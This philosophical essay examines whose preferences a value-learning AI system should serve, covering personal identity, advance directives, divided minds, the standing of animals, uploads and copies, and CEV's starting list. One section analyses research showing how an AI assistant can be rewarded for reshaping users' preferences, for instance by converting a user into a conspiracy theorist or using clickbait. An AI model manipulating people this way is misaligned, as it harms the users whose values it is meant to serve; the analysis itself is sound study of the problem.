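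A value learner should at least treat the directive as evidence of what Margo wanted when she wrote it, not of what she wants today. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's still *value* things, in the sense that they take pride in some of what they do and would feel they had failed if they stopped. If so, a patient's present self may still have values as well as pleasures, and a system should look for those values before it falls back on the directive.

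In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on a case involving a written directive for euthanasia. A woman with Alzheimer's had made a written request for euthanasia that would apply if she moved to a nursing home. Once there, she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said it was too soon. In 2016, a doctor put a sedative in her coffee and then gave her lethal drugs, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, and a lower court acquitted her.

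The Supreme Court left that outcome in place. It held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request when the patient can no longer express her will, if the request covers that situation. The law's other conditions still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must also watch for words or behaviour suggesting that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she signed. The ruling gives an earlier self considerable authority over a patient who is suffering. It would not permit euthanasia for anyone as contented as Margo, though her imagined directive only refuses treatment.

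### When the system can change the preferences it serves

An AI assistant, unlike the Russian's wife, may itself cause a person's change of mind and then score well for satisfying the preferences it produced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she asks for fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, so that she ends up eating badly and is sincerely pleased.

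Carroll and colleagues describe such situations with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. At each step t, the world is in a state sₜ and the person is in a cognitive state θₜ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action aₜ. A transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each combination of next world and next cognitive state, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and different reward functions can score the same event differently, so a designer has to specify which θ's reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best according to every reachable θ.

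In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this at −100, but the first exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If Bob's values at each moment determine the reward for that moment, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises moment-by-moment reward will have an incentive to cause the change, once it plans far enough ahead.

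They compare eight notions of alignment:

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards winning people over by any means |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would probably have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that path, and still permits some influence |
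| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no change allowed to how preferences would have developed | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Permits quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
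| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Optimizing initial reward can still lead a system to influence a person, which is surprising because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system serving Derek's original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Planning over shorter periods prevents slow manipulation, but a system that looks only one step ahead will still use clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust.

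Bob's case may seem easy because conspiracy theories are obviously bad for him, but the mathematics doesn't contain that information. With the same numbers, the unpopular action could be piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling their own example, and conclude that the formal structure may not identify the right notion of alignment.

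ParetoUD is meant to avoid judging which influence is legitimate. It permits a policy π only if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in the set of reachable states, and then rules out any permitted policy if another permitted policy is better for some θ and worse for none. In effect, every self that Bob could become has a veto, including selves he will never be. The result therefore depends heavily on which states count as reachable. If a head injury could leave Bob hating everything he now enjoys, the injured Bob may be able to veto a trip to the cinema. A designer could remove states that are too weakly connected to the present Bob, but she would then be using a criterion of identity to decide which selves have a veto.

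Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and want to limit it instead. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, measures how far the person at the end of the interaction would reject what happened. It has the same weakness as final reward, because a system could turn the person into someone who endorses what it did, though protecting against manipulation is one of the paper's aims. The proposal is a sketch, and somebody still has to choose the tolerances its limits depend on.

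A system can also hold people back without pursuing any goal of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose assistants keep a running model of their values. At each step an assistant's influence moves its user's values a fraction α of the way towards the model, experience moves them a fraction w towards whatever suits current conditions, and the model moves a fraction λ towards the user. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, and one leaves out neighbours and chance, these rules settle into a pattern in which the user's values trail conditions by

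v(1 + α/λ) / w.

Without the assistant's influence, the gap would be v/w. With that influence, it is five times as large if α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05. The assistant's model of the user's past was accurate, but acting on it gave her earlier selves extra weight relative to her present one. Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt faster. Their conclusion comes from a simulation that assumes there is a best set of values for given conditions, which many people would dispute.

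The incentive also exists for groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system serving a community could gain by making its members' preferences more alike.

### Is an idealised self still the same person?

Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's CEV under privileged reward because it gives authority to what people would want after learning and reflecting. Their own analysis covers only cognitive states that a person could reach, and they note that people may aspire to unattainable states. An idealised self may therefore never exist, in which case it has no brain or memories and is connected to the actual person only by an account of how she could have changed.

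Philosophers had already raised this problem for ideal adviser theories, which hold that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how one adviser could know what all her possible lives are like. Knowing them from the inside requires living them, but each life changes how she experiences the next. A woman who has already lived as a celebrated singer cannot find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village. Sobel doubts that the adviser would have a single standpoint for comparing the lives even if she forgot each one before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end. He also suggests that she might see her ordinary self roughly as people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off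 dead.

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the adviser's authority because someone who had absorbed so much information would differ greatly from the actual woman in character and concerns. If the adviser is in effect another person, her wishes are not necessarily a guide to what is good for the actual woman.

A natural reply is that an adviser does not have to be the person she advises. A doctor can know what is good for a patient, and Peter Railton's version of the theory is based on what the idealised self would want the *actual* self to want. But people trust a doctor because she knows medicine and cares about them. If the idealised self is a different person, nothing guarantees that she cares about the actual self, and a designer would have to build that concern in. She might be expected to care if she is the same person,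 but then the designer needs a reason to believe that she is still the same person after so much change.

Continuity is too easy to maintain when a system can influence the person whose values it is learning. By choosing which books someone reads and in what order, a system could perhaps turn a pacifist into a militarist through a hundred small steps, each strongly linked to the one before, and turn him back through another hundred. Both the militarist and the restored pacifist would count as continuations of the original person. Ku's Agential Identity is one attempt at a stricter criterion, which discounts changes that a person's own standards did not produce.

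Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson applied Sobel's objections to a version of CEV for one person in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). They discuss, as one remedy, replacing the single adviser with a parliament of extrapolated selves who know different things. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a related suggestion by Nick Bostrom, in which many simulated minds deliberate until they agree. With a parliament, no single adviser has to hold every life in mind, but its members still need weights, as Pettigrew's selves do.

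### Parts of one mind

Dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, is a striking case of a mind that appears divided at a single time. Patients have two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory that ordinary forgetting doesn't explain. The states may have different names, ages and wishes. Clinicians disagree about whether the disorder results mainly from childhood trauma or in large part from suggestion by therapists and the surrounding culture.

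A brain criterion counts such a patient as one person, but the memory criterion might count several if one state really cannot remember what another did. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested this in 2003 with 31 patients. They had one personality state learn some neutral words, then tested another state on them. Although 21 patients reported complete amnesia for the learning session, the words had carried over, and their recall and recognition scores did not differ from those of people without the disorder. The result might not hold for traumatic memories, but it suggests that a patient can sincerely report separate chains of memory while drawing on a single one.

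Treatment guidelines from the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation treat the patient as one person who experiences herself as several, and hold her responsible for what she does in any of these states. Many therapists aim to integrate the states. If each state were a person, successful integration would end several lives, and some patients fear it for that reason. A value-learning system can take that fear seriously without counting each state as a person, because the patient feels it. It would also be sensible for the system to record which state was speaking, for the same reason that it records the date.

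Some theories divide every mind into parts. Turchin and Denkenberger list one such theory, Sotala's multi-agent theory of mind. As part of it, Sotala explored Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, in 2019. In this therapy, "exiles" are parts that carry painful memories, "managers" arrange life so that nothing sets those memories off, and "firefighters" react when something does. A man whom classmates once humiliated may turn down invitations because of a manager and drink because of a firefighter. His drinking is then poor evidence that he likes alcohol. A learner that modelled the parts could infer that he might stop if the old memory hurt less.

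Jan Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, describes the mind as a collection of predictive models, some of which behave like agents with goals. He considers several things a system could align with. One is the outcome of bargaining among these parts, which the system could follow by, for example, doing whatever the person approves of when asked. Parts that lose the bargaining would then have no influence. The system could also try to align with the whole person, including how that person settles conflicts between the parts.

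These theories describe behaviour that a single utility function handles badly, but it is uncertain how real the parts are. Patients whose therapist expects exiles tend to find exiles, as patients of Jungians are said to have Jungian dreams. Other researchers divide the mind differently. Muehlhauser distinguished three systems: one that plans using a model of the world, one that repeats what has worked, and one that resembles reflex. He suggested basing extrapolated volition on the planning system alone. Kanwal and Tran use four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. If the same person can be divided into three, four or a dozen parts depending on the theory, the number of parts is a poor basis for allocating votes.

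If a system counts each part of a mind as an individual, a person can gain weight just by having more parts identified. Suppose Ann and Ben share a courtyard. Ann, who has not been to therapy, counts as one individual and prefers a quiet garden to a playground by 4 points. Ben's therapist has identified four parts in him. Three prefer the playground by 2 points each, and one prefers the garden by 1. If every part counts as an individual, Ben gets four times Ann's weight and the playground wins by 6 to 5. If Ben's parts share one vote equally, he prefers the playground by (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25 points, and the garden wins.

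Making the weights inside each person add up to 1 removes this advantage, but, as with duplicates, the system must first know which entries belong together. Ben's result would also still depend on how many parts he is described as having. If another therapist described his one garden-loving part as three, each with the same preference, his support for the playground would fall to (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5, although he had not changed. Weights should presumably reflect how much each part matters to him, not how many parts someone divides him into.

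Kanwal and Tran limit how much conflict a system may let build up between layers, instead of giving each layer a vote. They suggest measuring the conflict by comparing what each layer would choose. Suppose a dieter's appetite would choose cake with probability 0.9 and his long-term values would choose it with probability 0.1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures they mention, is then about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls to zero if he loses his craving, but also if he stops caring about his health, which is the kind of change Alice's assistant found to be the easiest way to please her.

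If the system aligned with the whole person, which is Kulveit's other option, Ben would weigh his own parts, and the designer would not need to know how many there were. This seems right for most people and most decisions. It works less well for the addict who wishes he didn't want the drug, because he wants help with the way he settles that conflict.

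## Which beings are included at all

Hardly anyone doubts that the addict's wishes should count, however a system weighs the parts of his mind. With other beings, the harder question is standing, or whether their preferences count at all. A zookeeper may easily tell her chimpanzees apart but be quite unsure whether a value learner should serve them.

One way to write this is to add a factor sᵢ to the sum over persons, which is 1 for anyone with standing and 0 for everyone else:

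W(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(x)

A criterion for telling persons apart determines the list of i but not the values of sᵢ, and a society can count people without giving them a say. The United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, counted three fifths of each state's enslaved population toward its seats in the House of Representatives. Enslaved people could not vote, so the rule gave more power to the states that enslaved them.

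### What each criterion suggests

A designer who chooses a criterion for identifying individuals also provisionally decides which beings have standing, because her list will omit any being that lacks the required feature.

| Case | Brain criterion | Memory criterion | Culture criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | In: the brain works | Doubtful: few memories or plans link one day to the next | Out: she has copied almost nothing yet |
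| Patient in a permanent coma | In only if keeping the body alive counts as functioning | Doubtful: old traces may survive, but no new links form | Out: he can no longer use ideas or pass them on |
| Dead person who left rich records | Out: the brain has stopped | Out, unless an archive can carry a chain | In: the ideas survive in the records and their readers |
| Person not yet born | Out until there is a working brain | Out: the chain has not begun | Partly in: the tradition that will raise her already exists |
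| Upload | Out if a brain must be living tissue, in if hardware doing the same work will do | In: the chain continues | In: it carries the same ideas |
| Chatbot trained on one person's writings | Out: it has no brain | Probably out: it has descriptions of a life and few of the intentions | In: it carries the ideas and spreads them |
| Great ape | Out: the brain is not human | Partly in: apes remember and plan | Partly in: apes copy local customs |

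The word "human" excludes apes from the definition, but it doesn't help tell individuals apart, since an ape's brain is as easy to count as a person's. A designer who includes the word has therefore already decided which beings have standing. If she removes it, the definition also covers apes, dogs and eventually honeybees, whose brains have about a million neurons, and she needs a separate rule for where to stop.

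The memory criterion doesn't depend on species. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans saved tools for later, in some tests overnight, which suggests that apes have at least short chains of intention. A newborn may have less than that, although she does have preferences. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found that babies less than three days old changed how they sucked on a dummy to hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's. Few parents would accept a rule that gave an orangutan a stronger claim to be included than their daughter. A defender of the criterion can reply that the baby is the start of a chain that will become strong, but the same is true of a fetus, so the defender would have to say how far back the chain goes.

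The culture criterion gives the strangest results. Apes have something like traditions. In 1999 Andrew Whiten and colleagues listed 39 behaviours, including ways of using tools and grooming, that were common in some chimpanzee communities and absent in others. But the criterion fits the archive and the chatbot, which both carry a dead novelist's ideas, better than it fits her newborn grandson, who carries almost none. Yet the grandson can be cold or hungry, while nothing can go well or badly for an archive.

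A dead woman's records may still be useful evidence of what she wanted. If a chatbot trained on them predicts that she would have wanted her letters burned, a value-learning system can use that prediction without giving the chatbot a say of its own. The system then has to decide whether the wishes of the dead count. Courts already hold that they do, to some extent, when they enforce wills.

### Whose wishes CEV starts from

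CEV also needs a starting list. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts with the billions of humans alive when the system begins. He explains this choice in response to a proposal that an AI should instead grant each individual's own extrapolated wishes. He argues that this would require defining an individual, and that programmers who fixed the definition permanently would have to get it right on their first try. If they start with living humans as a group, the group's extrapolated wishes can later add chimpanzees or replace the collective arrangement with an individual one. He thinks an individual arrangement could not be changed into a collective one, because individuals who each governed only their own affairs could not rewrite the whole system.

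Yudkowsky's discussion of infants shows that including a baby may not help her much. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, since that plan comes from her genes and her parents. A system that extrapolated her wants in isolation might turn her into an extremely capable infant instead of letting her grow up. Yudkowsky has similar worries about people with brain damage or dementia, whose own extrapolated wishes might not include being rescued. Other people's concern may protect all of them better than counting their own wishes would.

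Yudkowsky also considers whether a detailed enough prediction of a person would itself be a person. If so, a system working out what humanity wants would create new candidates for inclusion in the process. He would require that the simulations used for prediction not be sentient, and admits that this could bias the predictions or make them less accurate.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article that Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in 2023, defends the choice of living humans at greater length. It gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, humans who thought about it long enough would choose to protect them anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want dreadful things, such as to rule over other suffering animals. Third, CEV is meant to be an arrangement that people can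 accept instead of fighting over who controls the AI, and it doesn't need to include animals for that purpose because they won't join the fight.

The article concedes that the first two reasons alone would equally allow the programmers to extrapolate only themselves. The case for including other living people therefore depends mostly on the political reason, which also excludes the dead. As the article puts it, the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us." Living people are meant to be a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out.

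Small children, uncontacted tribes and frozen patients awaiting revival cannot fight over an AI either, but the article includes them. It gives four reasons: ignoring them would seem meaner than ignoring the dead, they will be present in the future, their relatives might object, and including them keeps the boundary simple. These reasons do not pick out the same group. Babies born next year will also be present in the future, and the dead have relatives too. And the boundary is not so simple if "alive" covers a frozen brain, which isn't functioning. The memory criterion better explains why frozen patients are included, because freezing may have preserved the links.

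A reader's comment below the article lists other groups that could be included: every creature that a system could plausibly extrapolate, every human who has ever lived, the people who would have existed in future generations, or living people weighted by their present influence. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent a fight, the natural method is to give everyone enough influence that no one would gain by fighting. That would favour the powerful over the weak. I think this is the most serious objection to the article's position. The aim of peace gives the tribe only a weak claim to be included, and if the aim is fairness, it is hard to see why it should stop at apes.

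The best argument against giving animals votes of their own is that people who care about them can protect them. According to Arbital's article, few people would be likely to gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence was meeting their needs, so a small minority who cared strongly could prevent it. This could work, but it makes the animals' protection depend on how many people care about them. Suppose that clearing a forest gives 100 people 1 point each, but 4 of them also lose 30 points each because they object strongly on behalf of the apes living there. The total is 100 − 120 = −20, so the forest stays. With only 3 objectors, the total is +10 and the apes lose their home, although their own situation is the same. If the apes' interests counted directly, and 20 apes would each lose 10 points, the total would be negative even if no human objected.

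### Letting the first members decide

Nick Bostrom lists many of the same doubtful cases in *Superintelligence* (2014), and asks whether each hemisphere of a split-brain patient should get its own weight. He describes the option of starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. He suggests that the exact boundary may not matter much, because marginal cases, such as fetuses, are few compared with the rest. That is plausible for coma patients but less so for children, since about a quarter of the people now alive are under fifteen.

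Bostrom also warns that, under this option, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds if the system acts only where the first members broadly agree. Yudkowsky had described a worse possibility, in which most people vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. The rule would harm none of the voters, and its victims would not exist at the time of the vote. He conceded that a majority might even remove the minority from the list.

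Seth Baum (2020, first published online in 2017) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers cannot leave the choice of whom to include to society, because society has no single combined view for an AI to find. Designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), and different decisions can produce very different AI behaviour. They must make these decisions before the system starts, because it cannot ask society who should be included without first being told whom to ask.

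Letting members vote on the list later doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a system starts with 100 members, who vote 60 to 40 against admitting 150 outsiders. If the designers had included those outsiders from the beginning, and all of them wanted to stay, the vote would have been 190 to 60 in favour of including them. In both cases, the vote keeps the list the designers chose. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic procedure cannot solve it, because any vote on who the people are requires first deciding who can vote.

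Yudkowsky can fairly reply that every procedure has to start somewhere, and that a list its members can extend is safer than one nobody can change. This supports starting with a list that can grow, but it does not show that living humans are the right first members. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025; this is Kevin Baum, a different author) point out more generally that combining people's views cannot replace a moral judgement and only moves it, often to where it is harder to see.

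### Doubtful humans

"All living humans" is probably too imprecise to program, since doubtful cases are easy to find. They include fetuses, coma patients, people with advanced dementia, feral children, drunk people, characters in dreams, and Neanderthals if scientists ever recreated them. People have also asked whether Hitler should be included and, more worryingly, whether autistic people should be.

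A drunk man is obviously human, but it is doubtful whether his shouting at midnight is good evidence of what he wants. The same goes for much of what small children say. A system should not exclude people because they are hard to read, since it can give someone full standing and still treat some of the evidence about him with caution. Whether a Neanderthal is human depends partly on how biologists draw the boundaries of a species, but biology does not determine whose wishes an AI should serve. A dream character has no wants apart from the dreamer's.

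Arbital's article describes a problem with including people who want others to suffer. Suppose the people included negotiate over the future, and the system picks one of them at random to rule if they fail to agree. Of these people, 99 per cent would each create a world worth +1 to everyone, while 1 per cent would create one worth −100 to everyone else. For an ordinary member, the expected value of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty future. The cruel 1 per cent could therefore demand nearly everything in exchange for agreeing. Yudkowsky credits this point to Thomas Cederborg and accepts that it rules out random dictatorship as a starting point for the negotiation.

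This seems to be a reason to exclude cruel people, but it could also be a reason to choose a different rule for negotiating. The article proposes a check in which the system first works out everyone's extrapolated wishes. The people who contributed to the project then vote yes or no on the result, also through their extrapolated wishes. If they reject it, the system repeats the calculation, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and if they reject the second result too, the system shuts down. The second calculation would therefore exclude parts of people rather than whole people, and only the contributors would have a veto.

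Anyone who can choose the definition of "human" can also influence what the system learns. Suppose one community has 50 adults and 10 children, and its neighbour has 40 adults and 30 children. The two disagree about everything, and children share their parents' wishes. The first community has a majority of 50 to 40 if only adults count, but including children gives the second a majority of 70 to 60, even though nobody has changed their mind or lied.

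Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias AI systems that follow a society's combined values by manipulating those values. Baum mentions fertility policy and genocide as extreme ways of changing the society itself. Changing the definition of a human is much easier than either, and fewer people would notice. A designer can make this harder by publishing the definition before anyone knows which side it favours.

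### Who "we" are

Writers who warn that AI could kill us all seldom explain whom they mean by "us". Sauchelli argues that the answer depends on what kind of thing a person is. If "us" means *Homo sapiens*, humanity would go extinct by slowly evolving into a new species, even if that species still read our books and spoke our languages. Many people who worry about extinction would not count that as extinction. He therefore considers a wider group that includes *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms related to them in the right way, for example by descent and by continuing their culture.

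An animalist, who holds that each of us is a living organism, can accept this wider group. But suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. According to Sauchelli, even this broadened animalism implies that humanity would die out, because the original organisms would be gone. The psychological approach, which holds that we are minds or selves, implies that the same people would have new bodies. It also implies that an event that broke everyone's chain of memories could end humanity even if every body stayed alive, a danger that animalists need not recognise.

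The two approaches give different answers about AI:

| View of what we are | When an AI system would be one of us |
|---|---|
| Animalism, including the broadened version | Never, if it is not biological |
| Psychological approach, if consciousness needs living matter | If it is conscious and runs on the right biological material |
| Psychological approach, if what matters is how mental states function | If it has consciousness and the required continuity of memories, intentions and character |

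If the last of these views is correct, some of us would survive a pandemic that killed every *Homo sapiens* but left such AI systems running. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, because he is not convinced that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have our kind of consciousness.

An animalist can reply that the psychological approach counts far too many beings as "us". An alien with memories and plans would also be a psychological being that lasts as long as its mental life continues, but it would hardly be one of us. Two beings can survive in the same way without belonging to the same group. Defenders of the psychological approach could add a further condition, such as a shared history, but that condition would not come from their theory of what a person is.

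The best reply on the psychological side is the case of people with artificial bodies. A woman whose heart and stomach are now plastic still asks for breakfast and worries about her son. It would be absurd for a value learner to drop her from its list because the organism is gone. An animalist can agree that she should stay on the list whether or not she is the same being as before, but must then give up the idea that only "we" have standing.

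Sauchelli thinks some animals deserve moral recognition although they are not part of humanity, and that AI systems might deserve it on the same terms. An animalist could therefore include a conscious AI, as she might a chimpanzee, without calling either of them human.

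## How the choice changes the count and the outcome

A designer who agrees to include a conscious AI still has to decide how many times to count it, because engineers can run one program on a hundred machines. Uploaded minds raise the same question, and so do people who open several accounts.

### What Harsanyi's theorem takes as given

Harsanyi's theorem, which he published in 1955, concerns choices between gambles. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function uᵢ, and that the system ranks them by the expected value of a function W. It also assumes that whenever every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the system. It follows that

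W(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(x) + c

for some weights wᵢ and a constant c, which affects no choice.

The proof first shows that W can depend only on the numbers u₁ to uₙ, because two gambles that give every person the same expected utility must have the same W. For each person, the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their values, and the same must be true for the system. Other mixtures work the same way, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Because W preserves these averages, it must be a linear function of u₁ to uₙ, which means a weighted sum plus a constant.

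Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the theorem leaves the weights undetermined. It also leaves the list of people undetermined, since the proof takes n people as given. Suppose Ann is on the list and the designer adds a duplicate of her with the same utility function. Everyone on the longer list is indifferent between two gambles exactly when everyone on the shorter list is, so the theorem's conditions hold for both lists or for neither. The theorem therefore gives no reason to count Ann once rather than twice.

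Merging people who disagree has a more serious effect. If the flatmates who share a music account appear as one listener with no preference between jazz and metal, the theorem requires the system to be indifferent too. If they are listed separately, the system may favour either kind of music, depending on the weights. A designer who merges them can therefore meet every condition of the theorem and still serve neither flatmate.

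### Are people too separate to add up?

In 1971, John Rawls objected to adding welfare across people. A woman may sensibly put up with a painful hour at the dentist because she will be the one who benefits. Rawls thought that utilitarians, who judge an action by the total welfare it produces, extend this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may bear the pain and another get the benefit. He wrote that their theory "does not take seriously the distinction between persons," a line quoted in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*.

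One answer is that utilitarians value each person separately. *Separateness of persons* compares them to art lovers who value each painting for itself, regret the loss of any one, and may still think a sacrifice worthwhile. Parfit replies that if a life consists only of physical and psychological links, its unity and its separation from other lives are less deep than people suppose. A utilitarian can then see each life as partly divided into stages, which makes it matter less who gets a benefit, without having to fuse everybody into one giant person.

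The argument can also support more concern for fairness, since on this view the boy who takes up smoking may be unfair to his older self. Parfit recognised that fairness would apply to more cases but might carry less weight in each, and he thought the loss of weight made utilitarianism more plausible. Someone already convinced that fairness matters a great deal could accept his view of persons and draw the opposite conclusion.

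The dispute affects which mistakes in the list matter for a designer. Suppose policy A gives Ann 10 points in youth and 0 in old age, and gives Ben 4 points in each. Policy B gives both of them 3 points in each. Adding everything up favours A by 18 to 12, however the designer divides the lives. A rule that helps whoever is worst off favours A if the units are whole lives, because the worst-off person gets 8 points under A and 6 under B, but it favours B if the units are stages, because the worst-off stage gets 0 under A and 3 under B.

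Duplicating Ann adds to the total but does not change the position of the worst-off person. A designer who stops using totals because of Rawls's objection can therefore worry less about copies, but must draw the boundaries between units more carefully.

### One vote, four counts

Suppose a district has to choose between keeping a meadow and building on it. Five villagers who share one tradition want to keep it. Three people from three other traditions want to build, and so does an uploaded mind that shares a tradition with one of those three. The upload no longer has a biological brain and is running as four identical copies.

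| What the system counts | For X | For Y | Length of list | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living biological brains | 5 | 3 | 8 | X |
| Hardware running a mind | 5 | 7 | 12 | Y |
| Memory chains, with identical copies counted once | 5 | 4 | 9 | X |
| Traditions | 1 | 3 | 4 | Y |

Everyone's preferences stay the same from row to row. The first two rows both use the brain criterion, but they have different winners because only one of them counts a computer as a brain, so people who agree on "one brain, one person" could still disagree about the meadow.

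The result for traditions looks unfair to the five villagers, who share one entry. A designer could weight each tradition by the number of people who carry it, but she would then have to count those people by one of the methods in the first three rows.

Strong preferences can outweigh the difference in counts. If each villager's preference about the meadow has a strength of 2 and everyone else's has a strength of 1, X wins 10 to 3, 10 to 7 and 10 to 4 in the first three rows. X still loses 2 to 3 if the system gives each tradition one entry with the average strength of its members' preferences.

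The example also shows that the brain and memory criteria differ little today. Without the upload, X wins 5 to 3 under each of the first three counts. Only the count of traditions would reverse the result, and it would do so in any ordinary district.

### Copies that vote and copies that feel

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if ordinary humans could make exact copies of themselves. They expect societies would amend their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible amendment would make the creator share their voting power with the copies. Under that rule, each copy of the upload in the meadow vote would have a quarter of a vote, and X would win by 5 to 4.

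This rule gives the same result as counting memory chains, without requiring anyone to decide whether the copies are one person. Shulman and Bostrom leave that question open, noting that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the original person.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that if minds that reliably support any cause could be mass-produced, society would have to either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. It adds that the law could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they had the same moral status as everyone else, to reduce the incentive to make them. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of democracy among uploads, warns that giving every running copy a vote would lead to severe limits on legal copying, although anyone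 rich enough to run copies would probably want some.

If four copies share one vote, a system must still decide whether their pain counts once or four times. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or one (Unification), and he defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world. Torturing somebody would also add none if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably exists somewhere, and under Unification nobody could ever cause new pain.

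Bostrom's second argument is about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is 2.7. People can trust their instruments because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences merged into one, there would be only one of each possible experience, so mistaken readings would be as common as correct ones. Both arguments rely on an unusual picture of the universe, but the point about torture is hard to reject whatever the universe is like.

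He leaves aside the question of how many persons there are, because one person could perhaps have two identical experiences at once. A value learner could therefore count the upload once in the meadow vote and still give four times the priority to relieving its pain. This seems sensible because the four copies have the same wish about the meadow, but each feels its own pain.

Even counting running hardware is harder than the table suggests. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart. Bostrom argues that one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to a different input by itself. Moving the halves apart doesn't change the number of minds. By contrast, a machine that doubles every component but recombines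 the signals after each step runs only one mind.

The figure of 7 for Y assumes that the upload's four copies run independently. If they are one computer with fourfold backup, Y gets 4 and X wins. Bostrom also argues that unreliable or partly separated hardware could produce a fractional number of identical experiences. A weight of 1.5 can be used in a sum but not in a list of persons, which has only whole entries.

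The individuation criterion also determines whether a thousand copies of one mind count as one individual or a crowd, which can matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can, and they list fast reproduction as one way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this confuses one individual who outweighs humans with a crowd that outweighs them together. Someone who accepts Rawls's objection might give way to one being in terrible need, but not to a thousand beings with small needs.

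### Minds inside minds

Counting minds would be difficult even if nobody ever copied one. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, argues that minds have no sharp boundaries and that big minds can contain small ones. He uses a thought experiment in which the people of China telephone one another in a pattern that carries out the functions of a brain. If the whole is conscious, there is one collective mind as well as all the citizens' minds. But the pattern would work almost as well without one unimportant citizen, and it is unclear whether "China minus one person" should be counted as a further mind.

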